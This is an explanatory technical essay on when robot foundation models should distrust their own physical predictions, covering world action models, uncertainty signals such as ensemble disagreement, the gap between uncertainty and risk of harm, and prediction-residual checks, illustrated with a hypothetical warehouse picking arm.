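# When a robot foundation model should distrust its own physical predictions and defer

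## What the robot predicts, and what it can do when the prediction is doubtful

A robot foundation model is a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. It is trained on data from many tasks and often many robots. Before such models, engineers usually trained a separate controller for each robot, task and workplace. Now a person can give an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the cup on the coaster", and the model produces the motor commands. Some models also predict what the robot's cameras will see next.

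The predictions are sometimes wrong, and the robot may act on them near people and breakable things. A robot defers when it stops acting on the model's plan and instead replans, slows down, stops, or passes control to another controller or to a person. It will break things if it defers too rarely, and it will need someone to watch it full time if it defers too often. A good benchmark score is little help in deciding how often it should defer. Kadam and Parsa (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, succeed in more than 90% of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but that both fall to 0% in a variant that moves the objects slightly from their training positions.

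### From camera images to a chunk of actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot foundation model that maps images and an instruction to actions, usually without explicitly predicting the future. Developers take a model trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot demonstrations to output motor commands. At each call, the VLA receives the current camera images, the instruction and, usually, readings from the robot's joints. It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of actions issued together, before it processes new inputs and plans again.

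Chunks help because large models are slow. OpenVLA runs at about 6 calls a second on a desktop graphics card, while smooth motion takes tens of commands a second. Chunking also reduces compounding error, in which each small mistake leaves the robot in a slightly less familiar situation for its next decision. However, unless something interrupts it, the arm finishes the chunk based on an old observation of the scene. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plain VLA also has no explicit means of anticipating delayed consequences or comparing alternative actions.

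A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe next, given the present situation and an action. Some world models predict camera images. Others predict a latent state, which is a compressed numerical description of the scene, and need not produce an image. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) explains that raw images are full of background, lighting and texture irrelevant to the task, and a model that predicts pixels may have to account for all of it. The drawback of latent predictions is that a person cannot look at one and see that, for example, a jar has tipped over.

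A world model needs a way to produce actions before it can control a robot. A world action model (WAM) is a robot foundation model that learns to predict future observations and actions together. Most WAMs begin as video generators, including NVIDIA's DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues presented in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). DreamZero starts with random noise in place of future video frames and actions, then refines both together over several passes into a short clip and a matching chunk of actions. After the robot carries out the chunk, the system replaces the predicted frames in its memory with the real ones, so that errors in one clip do not carry over into the next. Other WAMs generate the clip first and pass it to an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which actions lead from one frame to another.

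Generating video takes a lot of computing. A plain implementation of DreamZero on a single GPU needed about 5.7 seconds to produce a 1.6-second chunk. Its developers cut this to 150 milliseconds with newer hardware and many optimisations.

### A picking arm beside glass jars

A hypothetical warehouse arm takes items out of a bin and sets them on a shelf, next to a row of glass jars. A WAM drives it at 15 steps a second in chunks of 48 actions, so each chunk covers 3.2 seconds of motion. (DreamZero also uses 48-action chunks, but its robots run at 30 steps a second.) The arm makes 1,000 picks in an eight-hour shift, which allows 28.8 seconds for each pick, or nine chunks if the arm never pauses.

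Without help, 30 of the 1,000 picks would fail, about one every 16 minutes. The arm drops an item, crushes it, leaves it hanging over the edge of the shelf, or knocks a jar. Some of these failures are much more serious than others, since a dropped box of tea bags can go back in the bin but a broken jar may close the aisle. The other 970 picks need no help, so interrupting them wastes the warehouse's time.

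### Where a learned prediction enters

The arm's software can make physical predictions in several places, and where it makes one determines whether there is a prediction to check at run time.

Video prediction may be useful only during training. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, trained a model on video prediction and actions together, then removed the video prediction branch for use on the robot. The resulting model passes the current image through its video network once and produces a chunk of actions in 190 milliseconds, more than four times faster than existing WAMs that generate future video. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks, it succeeded in 91.8% of trials, while two variants that did generate future video reached 90.6% and 91.3%. Leaving video prediction out of training cut success to 83.8%. These results suggest that the benefit came almost entirely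 from training on video prediction rather than from generating video on the robot. The system in *Kairos* (2026) can generate future video or skip it at deployment to save computation.

In other designs, such as DreamZero and LingBot-VA 2.0, the prediction helps generate the actions. LingBot-VA 2.0 keeps predicting future latent states while the robot moves, according to *CSWAM* (2026).

A prediction can also help choose between plans. The system in *Cosmos Policy* (2026) can sample several candidate chunks, predict the state each would lead to, estimate how well the task would then turn out, and execute the best. For each candidate, it queries the world model three times and scores each predicted future five times, giving fifteen estimates. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses model-predictive control to search for actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to a goal image. The robot arms were in two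 laboratories that do not appear in the robot training data. In *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), a separate world model compares the futures of an ordinary policy's candidate chunks. The more those futures differ, the sooner the robot takes a new observation.

Finally, a separate monitor that never steers the arm may make the prediction. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a world model whose uncertainty flags failures as a two-armed robot handles cable. The monitor in *MAIA* (2026) uses camera images, planned actions and force readings to predict how contact should develop. A warehouse could use such a monitor alongside a plain VLA, because the monitor makes its own predictions.

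### Which designs leave something to check

A WAM that generates an explicit future does so before the arm moves, so its prediction can be compared with what the cameras then record. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) calls this a falsifiable prediction. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this comparison, which they call future-reality verification, though they note that few systems use predicted futures to decide when to replan. A Fast-WAM-type model provides no predicted future to compare with the camera images, so its operator must watch other signals or add a separate world model.

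Later experiments appear to weaken the case for skipping future prediction. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched WAMs with and without a generated future at run time. On familiar LIBERO tasks the two performed about equally, with success rates of 97.75% and 96.85%. When the testers changed conditions such as camera angle, lighting and object layout, the rates fell to 67.72% with a generated future and 53.75% without. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap on real robots. On three tasks absent from training, with 20 trials each, a model that generated the future averaged 80.0% and a Fast-WAM-style model averaged 13.3%. The results of Yuan and colleagues are compatible with these findings because their tests stayed close to the training data.

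WAMs will not necessarily keep producing futures that a monitor can use, because both groups then found ways to recover the lost ability without finishing the video. Zhou and colleagues' Simple-WAM passes the slots for future frames through the network once, while they still hold pure noise. Kapoor and colleagues' method takes internal features from a single evaluation of the video model and never decodes a future. Even DreamZero reaches its 150 milliseconds through a variant that makes one refining pass and derives clean actions from video that is still noisy. A robot can therefore act well without producing a prediction that an engineer can check, so a buyer who wants one now has to ask for it. The picking arm's WAM generates its future in full, and the warehouse accepts the delay.

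### A wrong future, a wrong action or a wrong judgement

Suppose the arm is about to set a bottle of shampoo on the shelf. The predicted clip may show the bottle standing upright when it will slip. The clip may instead show a feasible placement, but the actions issued with it push the bottle too far. It is also possible that the bottle ends up leaning on a jar, as the clip predicted, and the software wrongly counts this as a success.

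All three errors occur in practice. Most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video. Ye and colleagues observed that the robot faithfully carried out the motion shown, even when it was bad. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues' Fast-WAM-style model handled objects unrelated to the instruction or abandoned the target after a missed grasp. The underlying video model could predict plausible futures in those same settings, so the fault lay in turning its features into actions.

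Errors of judgement are harder to catch, because the prediction may be accurate. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is the Future Compatible?* that a predicted future should fit the actions that go with it as well as look plausible, and they measured the fit by comparing predicted with real observations. Successful runs usually scored higher than failed ones, but on some tasks, such as turning on a kitchen tap in simulation, failed runs scored higher. The robot had stalled, and a scene in which little moves is easy to predict. An arm frozen in front of the warehouse shelf would pass the same check. The robot therefore needs a separate test of whether the outcome is acceptable, such as whether the item is on the shelf and every jar is where it was.

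Seeing a failure is not enough to identify which of these errors caused it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may be unsuitable, or the command may have arrived late.

### Uncertainty that data can reduce, and uncertainty that it cannot

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of relevant data, and more data could reduce it. Suppose the bin contains a refill pouch made of a slick plastic that isn't in the training data. The camera shows the pouch's shape, but an image can leave mass, friction and contact uncertain, as Gao and colleagues note. The model may predict a firm grip because the pouch looks like the paper ones. A few hundred recorded grasps would probably fix this. For this one pouch, a small push before lifting might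 be enough, because the way it moves is evidence of those properties.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, which more data cannot remove. When the arm drops a rubber ball into a tray, tiny differences in height, spin and point of contact determine where the ball comes to rest. A model trained on a million drops could give accurate odds for each corner of the tray and still be unable to predict where the next ball will stop. What counts as random also depends on the equipment. A faster camera might detect the spin, and a model could then learn to predict some of what had looked random.

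With the pouch, the arm has good reason to defer to a person who has handled such plastic before. With the ball, a person cannot predict what will happen either, so it is better for the arm to change its action and lower the ball to the floor of the tray before letting go. A useful warning signal should distinguish the pouch from the ball. Measures such as ensemble disagreement (how far several separately trained predictors differ on the same input) are designed to do this.

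### What the robot can do instead

A fallback is whatever the robot does after an alarm. From the mildest to the strongest, the picking arm has these:

1. Replan. The arm drops the rest of the chunk, takes a new image and calls the model again. This costs a fraction of a second and works well when the scene has changed. It does little for the unfamiliar pouch, since the same model draws up the new plan.
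2. Slow down. The arm keeps to its path at a lower speed. The cameras get more looks per centimetre of travel, and a collision with a jar carries less energy.
3. Retreat. The arm backs away to a position that is safe to wait in, such as the space above the bin. The way back has to be clear too.
4. Stop. The arm holds still. That suits a machine bolted to the floor; a walking robot that freezes may fall over.
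5. Switch to a backup controller, a simpler controller, verified or checked at run time, that takes over from the learned policy. Here it might do no more than carry the item to a reject tray along a fixed route.
6. Call a person, who corrects the plan, drives the arm remotely or walks over and moves the item by hand. This is usually the slowest option and the most expensive, but the person may know something that none of the robot's software contains.

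A robot can escalate its response one step at a time. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) built a method with three steps. After an alarm, the robot pauses, then slightly changes its position, then resets to a state that a model of past successes rates as safe. They tested the method on one arm that reached for a door handle and another that placed objects, and it raised the success rate when people interfered or the motion went wrong.

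The picking arm can work upwards like this over the bin, because fumbling an item loses only a few seconds. Once a bottle is touching a jar, there may be no time to try the lower rungs, and retreating could pull the jar off the shelf.

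## Reading the model's uncertainty before it acts

A warning is most useful before the arm moves, when the robot can still use any fallback. At that point there is no outcome yet to compare with the prediction, so any uncertainty score must come from the inputs, the predicted future and the values the network computes in between. Researchers have found several ways to compute such a score. The scores often track how wrong a forecast is likely to be, but they are much worse at predicting whether anything will break.

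### Ensemble disagreement

The best-established method is to train several models and check whether they agree. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) built PETS, a system of five small neural networks. Each network takes the robot's state and a proposed action and outputs a probability distribution for the next state, with a mean μ (the best guess) and a variance σ² (how much scatter to expect around it). To make the networks differ, the researchers trained each one on a random sample of the same recordings, drawn with replacement, so some recordings appear more than once in a sample and others not at all.

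Ensemble disagreement is the spread of the means. For E networks, a common form is

u(s, a) = (1/E) Σₑ ‖μₑ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a)‖²

where s is the state, a the action, μₑ the mean from network e, and μ̄ the average of all the means. Where recordings are plentiful, every network has fitted much the same facts and u is close to zero. Where they are scarce, training does little to pull the networks together, and u grows. More data shrinks it, so it serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The average of the variances, (1/E) Σₑ σₑ², covers the aleatoric part.

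Suppose five networks predict how far an item will slip through the picking arm's gripper during a lift. For a cardboard carton they predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 cm, and the square root of u is less than a millimetre. For the slick refill pouch they predict 0, 1, 4, 9 and 11 cm, and the square root of u is 4.3 cm. When the arm is about to drop the rubber ball into a tray, all five might put the mean resting place at the centre, each with a standard deviation of 8 cm. Their disagreement is near zero despite the large scatter, so an ensemble can be used to distinguish the ball's predicted scatter from the networks' disagreement about the pouch.

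PETS used this spread for planning rather than as an alarm. It simulated each candidate sequence of actions many times, dividing the simulations among the five networks, and favoured the sequence with the best average result. On a simulated running robot, it needed an eighth as much data as a strong method without a world model. MBPO, a successor from 2019, trains a controller partly on runs predicted by its world model. Each predicted run starts from a recorded state and stops after a fixed number of steps, which limits how far errors can build up.

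Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, took on a harder case, in which the robot must learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot correct its model by trying things out. A controller trained inside such a model may exploit places where the model is wrong in its favour. MOPO therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward r that the controller earns there:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

The constant λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is set accordingly, a controller's penalised score inside the model is a lower bound on its score in the real world. No one can check that condition on a real robot, so in practice MOPO uses a rule of thumb and sets u to the largest variance that any network in the ensemble outputs. Other papers sometimes cite MOPO for penalising disagreement between the networks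 instead, and researchers have since run it that way too, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) recounts.

The case for ensembles is still strong where the state is a short list of angles and speeds. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) use a learned model only where its epistemic uncertainty stays under a threshold. They also cut an imagined run short once its accumulated uncertainty passes a second threshold. A small one-wheeled robot learned to race with this method and clearly outperformed a conventional planning controller after 11 minutes of practice on the real machine.

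The picking arm's WAM predicts video, and training five copies of it would take about five times as much compute. It takes less compute to keep one large model and train several small networks to predict its next latent state.

### Variance from a single network

A single network can also output a variance with almost no extra computation. Chua and colleagues warned that this variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. Training adjusts it only where there are recordings to fit, so the variance for an unfamiliar pouch might be large or small.

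The monitor in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* nevertheless worked well using predicted variance. The researchers trained its world model only on successful runs, then averaged the standard deviations across the predicted latent state to get one score per step. In the main test, a technician more than 7,000 miles away used a two-armed robot to plug in data-centre cables. The usual failure was a dropped cable.

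The test set held 7 normal runs and 9 failed ones. The variance score classified 92.0% of them correctly, averaged over 32 ways of splitting the normal runs between setting the threshold and testing it. A score based on the same model's prediction errors reached 87.9%. On 16 runs that gap amounts to less than one run, so it is little evidence of which score is better. Both scores do appear to carry information about whether a run failed, since a method that measured only how smoothly the robot moved got 42.6%.

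In one failed run, the variance rose before the cable fell, while the grippers still visibly held it. It also rose during grab attempts that the technician abandoned without harm, probably because such attempts were rare in the training recordings. The variance responds to how rare a situation is, and it worked well as a failure alarm here because the training set contained only successes at one job, so most unfamiliar situations were also bad. For a foundation model trained on many tasks, unfamiliarity is a less reliable sign of failure.

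### Three signals from one generative model

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for warnings inside one large world model, without an ensemble or extra training. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

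The model works in three stages. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state, a dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the action, and a decoder turns that predicted state back into an image. Hansen and Wang call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from reality, and they sort hallucinations by the stage where they arise.

In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model might redraw it with the player in the right place but the walls of a maze from its training data. Similarly, the picking arm's model could redraw the slick pouch as a paper one. In an action-marginalised hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. The researchers test for this by shuffling the actions among examples. If the prediction error barely changes,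 the model was not using them. A scene-diverging hallucination contains an event that is impossible under physics or the rules of the game, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang propose one signal for each kind:

1. The round-trip residual is u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, where ẑ is the predicted latent state. The system decodes the prediction into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result has moved. A corrupted scene tends not to survive the trip.
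2. Flow instability, u_f, uses the way the dynamics network works. The network starts from random noise and refines it into the next latent state over a few steps, producing an estimate of the finished result at each one. The signal is how much that estimate still shifts during the second half of the steps. When the situation and the action determine the outcome well, the estimate settles early.
3. Inter-seed variance, u_s, requires several predictions from the same situation and action, each starting from different random noise. The signal is the variance among them.

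All three signals rise when a lot is moving. Without a correction, a fast swing that the model predicts well could score higher than a slow placement that it predicts badly. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by m, the typical change in the latent state from one step to the next.

They tested the normalised signals on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the 200 training tasks. Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80, in absolute value, with prediction quality, measured as the improvement over repeating the last frame. They also calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect signal. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for detecting predictions no better than a repeated frame, and between 0.87 and 0.89 for detecting ignored actions.

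The AUCs compare whole tasks, so they show which tasks the model handles badly, but an alarm in the warehouse would need to identify dangerous moments within a single task. Motion alone (m) scored 0.927 on the repeated-frame test, higher than the round-trip residual's 0.919. Repeating the last frame is a good forecast when little moves, so the label itself depends on motion, and dividing by motion may account for part of the signals' success. On ignored actions, m scored only 0.803, and the signals have a clearer advantage.

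The best evidence that the signals detect missing data comes from the ten held-back tasks. At first, the model's predictions on these tasks were far worse than a repeated frame, and the normalised round-trip residual was about 3.8. After further training on new recordings, including 50 per task from people playing freely, the model's predictions became clearly better than a repeated frame and the residual fell to 1.0. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should fall in this way when a model is trained on relevant data.

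Inter-seed variance is harder to interpret. Hansen and Wang treat it as epistemic, but a generative model that has learned perfectly how rubber balls behave should also produce a different resting place from each seed. High variance could mean that the model doesn't know how the pouch will behave, or that the ball's motion is inherently unpredictable. Inter-seed variance also requires the most computation of the three for the picking arm, which would have to generate several futures for every chunk. All of these results come from simulation, with a model much smaller than the largest now in use. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results hold for billion-parameter models or for real robots with noisy sensors.

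### Imagined futures that drift back to the familiar

A world model can predict further ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that disagreement between networks can become a misleading sign of uncertainty when a model does this. They studied the recurrent state space model, the latent world model in the widely used Dreamer family of learning agents, on four simulated tasks. Alongside it, they trained five small networks to predict the next latent state and used the disagreement among those predictions as the uncertainty score.

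The researchers started imagined runs of 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar states, then executed the same actions in the simulator and measured the distance between the predicted and true positions of the robot's body. This error grew in both groups. Disagreement stayed low throughout the runs from familiar states. In the runs from unfamiliar states, it started high but soon fell to the same low level, even as the predictions kept getting worse.

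Berger and colleagues attribute this to attractors in the latent model, regions that its training data covers well and towards which imagined runs drift. Once a run arrives there, the five networks agree because each was trained on many such states, even though the real robot is not in that situation. By contrast, on a similar task, an ensemble that predicted joint angles and speeds directly produced runs that became unstable when started from unfamiliar states, and its disagreement rose along with the error. The latent model also tended to overestimate reward, possibly because the trained robot had been doing well in the familiar regions.

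Part of the fall in disagreement may come from how the researchers picked their unfamiliar starting states. They chose those with the highest disagreement, and extreme readings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This selection effect cannot explain the runs from familiar states, where the error grew and the score stayed flat. The evidence for attractors comes from plots of a few runs, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation rather than a firm finding.

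The main concern for the picking arm is the length of its forecast. Its chunk of 48 actions is nearly as long as Berger and colleagues' runs. The same drift may not occur, though, because its WAM refines the whole clip together instead of predicting each step from the last. If the warehouse adds a separate latent model as a monitor, it should give most weight to disagreement over the first few steps, where Berger and colleagues still found disagreement informative. The warehouse should also update the monitor with real images as often as it can. In Berger and colleagues' tests, runs that took in a new observation at every step stayed accurate when they started from familiar states and recovered when they started from unfamiliar ones. Summing uncertainty along the run, as Frauenknecht and colleagues do, would not help much here, because a run that has drifted into familiar states adds little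 more uncertainty to the sum.

Another approach is to check whether a predicted state is possible. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network on recorded transitions to score how far a predicted latent state is from any that could follow the current one. On two simulated navigation tasks, the score separated accurate from inaccurate predictions with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.69. This method can catch a wall that dissolves or an object that appears from nowhere. It misses errors that are physically possible, such as the shampoo bottle that stands upright in the clip but slips in reality, because nothing in the predicted state distinguishes them from correct predictions.

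### A penalty on uncertainty that did not prevent collisions

The work discussed so far tests whether a score tracks errors in the forecast. *Learning from World Feedback* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026; not Hansen's co-author Xiaolong Wang) tests whether it tracks harm. In its simulation, a robot crosses a square arena ten metres wide, among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot uses lidar to measure distances by laser in 32 directions. At each step, a planner predicts the outcomes of 50 sequences of ten actions. It picks the sequence with the lowest total of remaining distance to the goal, λ times a risk term, and a small penalty for effort, then carries out the first action.

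Wang kept the world model and the planner fixed and changed only the risk term. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Shortest lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The harder the planner avoided uncertainty, the more often the robot crashed. Wang attributes this to uncertainty and collision risk being high in different places. Disagreement was highest in open parts of the arena that the training data covered thinly. Collisions happen at the edges of obstacles, and an obstacle that the robot has already observed is quite predictable. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108, with 0.21 near fixed obstacles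 and −0.06 near moving ones. A planner that avoids uncertainty therefore steers away from open space and into narrow gaps whose layout it can predict.

The evidence that the uncertainty penalty failed to reduce collisions is stronger than the evidence that it increased them. With 200 episodes, each rate in the top row has a margin of about six points either way, so the ranges around 26% and 34% overlap. Wang's significance test compares the penalty with the learned collision predictor rather than with no penalty.

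The comparison also favours the obstacle signals. The planner computes the shortest lidar distance along an imagined path by tracing rays against a map of where the obstacles are now. The simulator records a collision when the robot comes within 5 cm of an obstacle. The distance to the nearest obstacle is therefore nearly the same measure as the collision label, so its AUC of 1.00 is expected.

Disagreement had much less to work with. The ensemble had only three members, against five in PETS. As the paper's appendix describes them, they predict the robot's own position and velocity from its present position, velocity and action. The obstacles move to new places every episode, so such networks have little way of reflecting where they are. (The appendix lists the same inputs for the learned collision predictor, whose AUC was 0.97. That is hard to explain unless the description leaves something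 out.)

Wang limits the claim to robots that see only part of their surroundings and face sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better in smooth, fully observable settings. The picking arm meets both of Wang's conditions, since a bottle can hide the jar behind it and a jar either breaks or doesn't. But the arena is a flat simulation with lidar, and nobody has repeated the experiment there with cameras and a large video model.

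### Testing a signal against outcomes

Wang's most useful proposal applies beyond the arena. Before using any score to measure risk, an engineer should collect cases with known outcomes and check whether the score was higher in the bad ones. Wang would reject a score if its absolute correlation with the outcome is below 0.3 or its AUC is below 0.65. Ensemble disagreement fails both tests, at 0.108 and 0.60. A score that passes should get the smallest penalty weight λ that meets the safety target, because a heavier penalty stops the robot from reaching its goal. The operator should keep calculating the AUC during operation and switch to a more directly measured signal if the AUC falls.

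The warehouse could run this test on a single shift recorded without any deferral. With 30 failed picks and 970 successful ones, there are 29,100 pairs of one failure and one success. A score with an AUC of 0.60 ranks the failure higher in 17,460 of those pairs, compared with about 14,550 by chance. An AUC that low doesn't justify many interruptions.

The answer also depends on what counts as a bad outcome. A score might predict dropped pouches well but broken jars badly. If most of a shift's failures are drops, the overall AUC would hide this weakness. The warehouse should calculate a separate AUC for contact with a jar, even if it takes weeks to collect enough cases. The test doesn't determine the threshold score at which the arm should defer.

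### Uncertainty about the next state and risk of harm

The favourable and unfavourable results conflict less than they appear to. Hansen and Wang's AUCs of around 0.9 are for detecting bad forecasts, while Wang's 0.60 is for detecting collisions, and a score can do well on the first task and badly on the second. Berger and colleagues accept that disagreement is informative about the next step but object to relying on it over a long imagined run.

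How a score is used also matters. Wang's penalty steered the robot, so a poor score moved it into worse places. The same score used as an alarm would have caused needless stops and missed collisions, but it would not have sent the robot into the gaps. A warehouse that has not tested a score should therefore use it to trigger a fallback before letting a planner optimise against it.

The real disagreement is over whether uncertainty can stand in for risk, and here Wang has the better of the argument. The risk of an action is its expected harm:

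risk(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × h(s′)

Here p is the probability of each possible next state s′, and h is the harm if that state occurs. Uncertainty scores measure how spread out p is, or how uncertain the model's estimate of p is, but they don't measure h. MOPO's penalty also leaves out h, because λ is a single constant. The penalty for a centimetre of uncertainty is the same over the bin as beside the glass.

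Suppose the arm lifts the pouch over the bin, and the model predicts where the pouch will end up with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The nearest jar is 60 cm away, so the worst likely outcome is a dropped pouch. Next, the arm sets down a familiar bottle. The model predicts that it will come to rest 1 cm from a jar, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If the errors follow a bell curve, the bottle will touch the jar about 2.3% of the time. An alarm based only on uncertainty would stop the arm from moving the pouch but let it set down the bottle, even though the bottle is more likely to hit a jar.

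A better score for the risk of striking a jar would divide the clearance by the uncertainty, which gives 15 standard deviations for the pouch and 2 for the bottle. This score requires the jars' positions and an uncertainty estimate that is not falsely low. The warehouse would also keep the plain uncertainty score to decide when the arm should slow down or call someone about an unfamiliar item.

No score computed before the action can reveal an error caused by something missing from its inputs. Two situations with the same images, joint readings and instruction get the same score, apart from random noise in the calculation. If a cleaner has left an invisible slippery film on a shelf, the picture still matches thousands of ordinary placements in the training data, so five networks will agree and different seeds will give similar futures. At best, a model that had seen some slippery shelves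 would give every clean-looking shelf the same small chance of being slippery. A walking robot faces the same problem on a floor that has become slippery but still looks dry.

A change in physics can raise the model's uncertainty once it affects the robot's inputs. The cable-handling monitor was also tested on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. The model's variance generally rose when the friction under the block was halved or removed, although the block looked the same. The model takes in a short history of images and movements, and a block that slides too far makes that history unusual. In the shelf example, this kind of evidence appears only when the bottle starts to slide, and the most direct way to use it is to compare the bottle's motion with the model's prediction.

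## Comparing the prediction with what happens

Once the bottle starts to slide, the cameras provide evidence that did not exist before the arm moved. A prediction residual is the difference between what the world model predicted and what the robot then observed. To use it, the software keeps the predicted future while the arm moves, takes a new image, compares it with the prediction for that moment, and decides whether the rest of the chunk still makes sense. In its simplest form the residual is

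d_t = dist(ẑ_t, z_t)

where ẑ_t is the latent state predicted for time t, z_t is the latent state computed from the camera image at that time, and dist is a measure of distance. The picking arm's chunks last 3.2 seconds. If a bottle slips after half a second and nothing checks, the arm spends the other 2.7 seconds acting as though it still had a firm grip.

A residual can reveal an error that the model was confident about. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a separate world model to monitor a VLA on simulated household tasks. They recorded how uncertain the VLA was when it issued a chunk, and computed a risk score from the residuals that followed. Runs with low uncertainty but high risk made up a quarter of the runs they examined, but 48.4% of the failures.

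### Why raw image difference is a poor trigger

A robot that replans whenever the average pixel difference between the predicted and actual camera images exceeds a threshold may miss failures or replan unnecessarily when the lighting changes. Suppose the picking arm's camera records 640 by 480 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. A passing forklift casts a shadow that darkens half the image by 20 levels, for an average difference of 10. Later the gripper misses an item, and its absence changes a patch of 60 by 60 pixels by 80 levels, for an average difference of 0.9 across the whole image. A threshold low enough to catch the missed grasp would also make the arm replan for every such shadow.

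In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang and colleagues tested two simple triggers of this kind, one comparing pixels and the other latent states. On five hard simulated tasks with randomised scenes, the robot succeeded in 73.2% of runs with the pixel trigger and 72.2% with the latent one. It succeeded in 74.0% when it ignored the comparison and always executed 64 actions before replanning. When the scenes were not randomised, the pixel trigger did slightly better than executing a fixed number of actions. With 500 runs per method, chance could explain any of these gaps.

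Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, found a clearer difference between pixel error and a trained verifier. Pixel error ranked failed runs above successful ones with an AUC of 0.956. But at a threshold meant to allow alarms on 5% of successful runs, it caught only 67.6% of failures, while the verifier caught 97.1%. These percentages fit a test set of 34 failures, of which pixel error caught 23 and the verifier 33.

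Distance-based checks can remove some of the harmless variation. Liu and colleagues standardize each residual using the mean and standard deviation of residuals from successful runs. They then use a small network to detect residuals that persist or grow, because contact and sensor noise often cause brief spikes. They also restart the prediction from each new observation so old errors don't accumulate.

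### A trained check on the remaining actions

Wang and colleagues' own method, FFDC (Future Forward Dynamics Causal Attention), estimates whether the robot can still carry out the next planned actions, which is a narrower question than whether two images match. It takes as input those actions, the latest real image, the predicted frames just before and after the present moment, and the WAM's encoding of the instruction. Each predicted frame can use information only from earlier frames and actions, which encourages the network to relate actions to their effects.

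The WAM computes everything the check needs, except the real image, before the robot starts moving. FFDC stores those results and encodes only the new image at each check, which takes 0.015 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. A competing method, SGAC, runs the WAM again to get a new plan and compares it with the old one, which takes 1.9 seconds. The picking arm takes a step every 67 milliseconds, so an FFDC check would fit within one step, while a new WAM call would last 28 steps, more than half a chunk.

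For training, Wang and colleagues labelled action segments as executable or not. The good examples came from demonstrations and a few successful runs. The bad ones came from a few failed runs and from demonstrations that the researchers corrupted in four ways:

- swapping actions within a segment
- reversing the gripper command
- adding random noise to the second half
- shrinking the movements towards the end

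FFDC outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. If it falls below 0.5, the robot discards the rest of the current action chunk and replans. In one run, a simulated robot hanging up a mug completed a 64-action chunk, broke off the next after 32 actions as confidence fell, and finished with a new plan. A robot that ignored the drop in confidence failed.

Corrupted demonstrations are easy to produce but are a limited substitute for real failures. Reversing a gripper command imitates a failure caused by a wrong command, whereas the slick refill pouch can slip even when every command is correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their training examples may not cover the full range of real deviations.

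### How much the check contributed

Success on the five hard randomised tasks rose from 54.2% to 76.4%. Most of that gain came from changes to the WAM, Motus, rather than from FFDC.

| System | Success |
|---|---|
| Original Motus, 16-action chunks | 54.2% |
| Motus trained and run with 64-action chunks | 68.0% |
| The same, with training that starts from all stages of a task | 74.0% |
| The same, with FFDC | 76.4% |

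FFDC accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the gain, or 12 more successes in 500 runs, which could be chance. Success rose from 33% to 44% on hanging the mug and from 86% to 93% on ordering blocks by size, but fell by two points on each of the other three tasks. Across all 50 randomised RoboTwin tasks, success was 87.4% with fixed 64-action chunks and 88.2% with FFDC.

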